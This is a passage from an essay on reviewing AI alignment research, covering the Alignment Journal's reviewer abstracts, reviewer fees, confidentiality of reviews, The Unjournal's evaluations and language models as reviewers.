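One of the three reviewer abstracts the journal has republished is about Aryeh Brill's paper "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence". Brill models an AI system with a fixed capacity, which it can use for circuits that each handle a single task or for circuits that help with every task but take up more capacity. In the paper's own abstract, Brill writes that general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once a model is large enough. A reader could easily take this to mean that a company training ever larger systems should expect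 a sudden jump in general ability.

The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explains that nothing in Brill's model is learned. The result describes the best way to divide a given capacity, and the model leaves out training, the supply of data and computing power. The claim about abrupt emergence therefore holds for the best allocation, but the paper doesn't show that training would find it. Brill's readers get this warning with the paper, while Alex Turner added a similar one to his power-seeking post years after it appeared.

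Saurous's note identifies a specific claim and limits its scope without disputing the mathematics. Saurous also says that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at the threshold, and that nobody knows which values of the model's parameters are realistic. The note would be even better if the point about training came directly after the sentence on abrupt emergence, since a hurried reader might not connect them.

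Another reviewer abstract, by Daniel Herrmann, is less consistent. It covers Abram Demski's paper on when an agent would choose to rewrite its own way of making decisions. Herrmann clearly explains why the paper's framework suits one family of decision theories better than its rivals, which makes the framework less useful for choosing between them. Herrmann also warns that the theorems rest on "strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny" but identifies only some of them. The journal chose these examples to promote the idea, so typical ones may be worse.

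The journal now expects to pay far more than ODYSSEY did, at roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and about $3,000 per paper. Under one draft scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, and this base fee doubles if the review is excellent. The reviewer also earns $100 for each week they finish early and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. LessWrong's reviewers mostly do similar work unpaid. Some government researchers and foreign students can't accept payment, so the journal offers to donate their fee to charity, which it admits is a weaker incentive.

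### Whether the full reviews should be public

The Alignment Journal keeps the review discussion confidential for two reasons. Its organisers think public discussions are less honest and more combative, partly because junior reviewers fear reprisals. They also think a transcript is hard to use because it contains digressions, as well as disputes that the participants later settle.

eLife's practice weakens the second reason. Its reviews can be very long, but the assessment at the top gives a short account, and people who want the detail can read on. In the Homo naledi case, the detail was worth having. The argument about joined bones would help any reader judge the claim, and the final assessment doesn't mention it.

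The worry about reprisals is more serious, but it is mainly a reason to withhold reviewers' names. eLife currently publishes reviews without naming the reviewers, though it plans to let them sign again. The Alignment Journal plans to normally name the reviewers of accepted papers but keep their reports private. The reviewers of the Homo naledi paper were blunt even though they knew anyone could read their comments. That is only one paper, and they might have been blunter in private.

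Hiding names may also work less well in alignment research. The field is small, and the journal notes that a language model might identify an anonymous reviewer from a published discussion. It would therefore be reasonable to start with private reviews. But the journal concedes that readers then have to trust one reviewer's summary of a dispute instead of examining it themselves. Publishing edited, unsigned reviews along with the abstract would be a better compromise, at least when the reviewers agree.

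### Work that nobody submits

By early September 2026, the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It doesn't seem to have published any papers yet. Paul Christiano, who replied to "AGI Ruin", is on its advisory board, and Vanessa Kosoy, one of LessWrong's most active reviewers, is a senior editor.

Even a successful journal of this kind would miss most of the arguments that people already rely on. It can assess only what authors submit, and it expects to reject position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. It can't put a reviewer abstract beside Yudkowsky's parable, which has been online since 2007. The journal welcomes refutations of published results, but a refutation would be a separate paper, and most people who cite a criticised paper don't cite the criticism.

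The Unjournal commissions experts to evaluate existing research, mostly in economics and social science, and publishes their reports, numerical ratings and any reply from the authors. Reinstein (2025), in *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal*, counts 83 evaluations of 45 papers in 2024 and 2025. A paper on water treatment and child mortality received 50 out of 100 in one evaluation and 85 in another. Its authors replied in more than 10,000 words and updated the paper, and the main result largely held up. Two evaluators gave a study of the mental health charity StrongMinds almost the same scores, 85 and 87, but one was much more critical of the study's subjective choices, which readers couldn't have learned from the scores alone.

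The Unjournal has evaluated a few works related to AI safety, including a survey of expert opinion on how AGI companies should manage risk and a forecasting tournament on existential risks. The survey's only evaluator rated it 4 out of 5 for the standard of journal it deserved. That rating measures the quality of the research, not whether the recommended practices would make AI safer. None of the AI-related works The Unjournal lists is one of the field's founding essays.

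The Unjournal has considered reviewing a more recent forum post, in which the philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning might be close to an "effective limit" as a way of improving language models. Ord based his estimate on slopes read from charts whose axes had no numbers, so an evaluator could check it step by step. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) reports that six months later nobody had done so independently. By then newer experiments had changed the evidence, and The Unjournal was asking its advisers whether a review was still worthwhile. It also had no settled strategy for AI safety. Older conceptual arguments would suit it better in one respect, because they go out of date more slowly.

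Language models could speed up this work. The Alignment Journal describes a preliminary comparison in which the best models tested agreed with human evaluators on papers' overall ratings about as well as the humans agreed with one another. But the samples were small, and a model can agree on a rating without finding the right faults.

Human reviewers are also affordable. At $3,000 each, reviews of twenty founding essays would cost $60,000, near the low end of the Alignment Journal's estimate for producing one typical American research paper. Putting the reviews where readers will see them is harder. The Unjournal publishes evaluations on its own site, so people who read the original elsewhere may never see them. LessWrong's moderators could link to a commissioned review at the top of an essay posted there, much as they already display critical reviews on the page of past winners.
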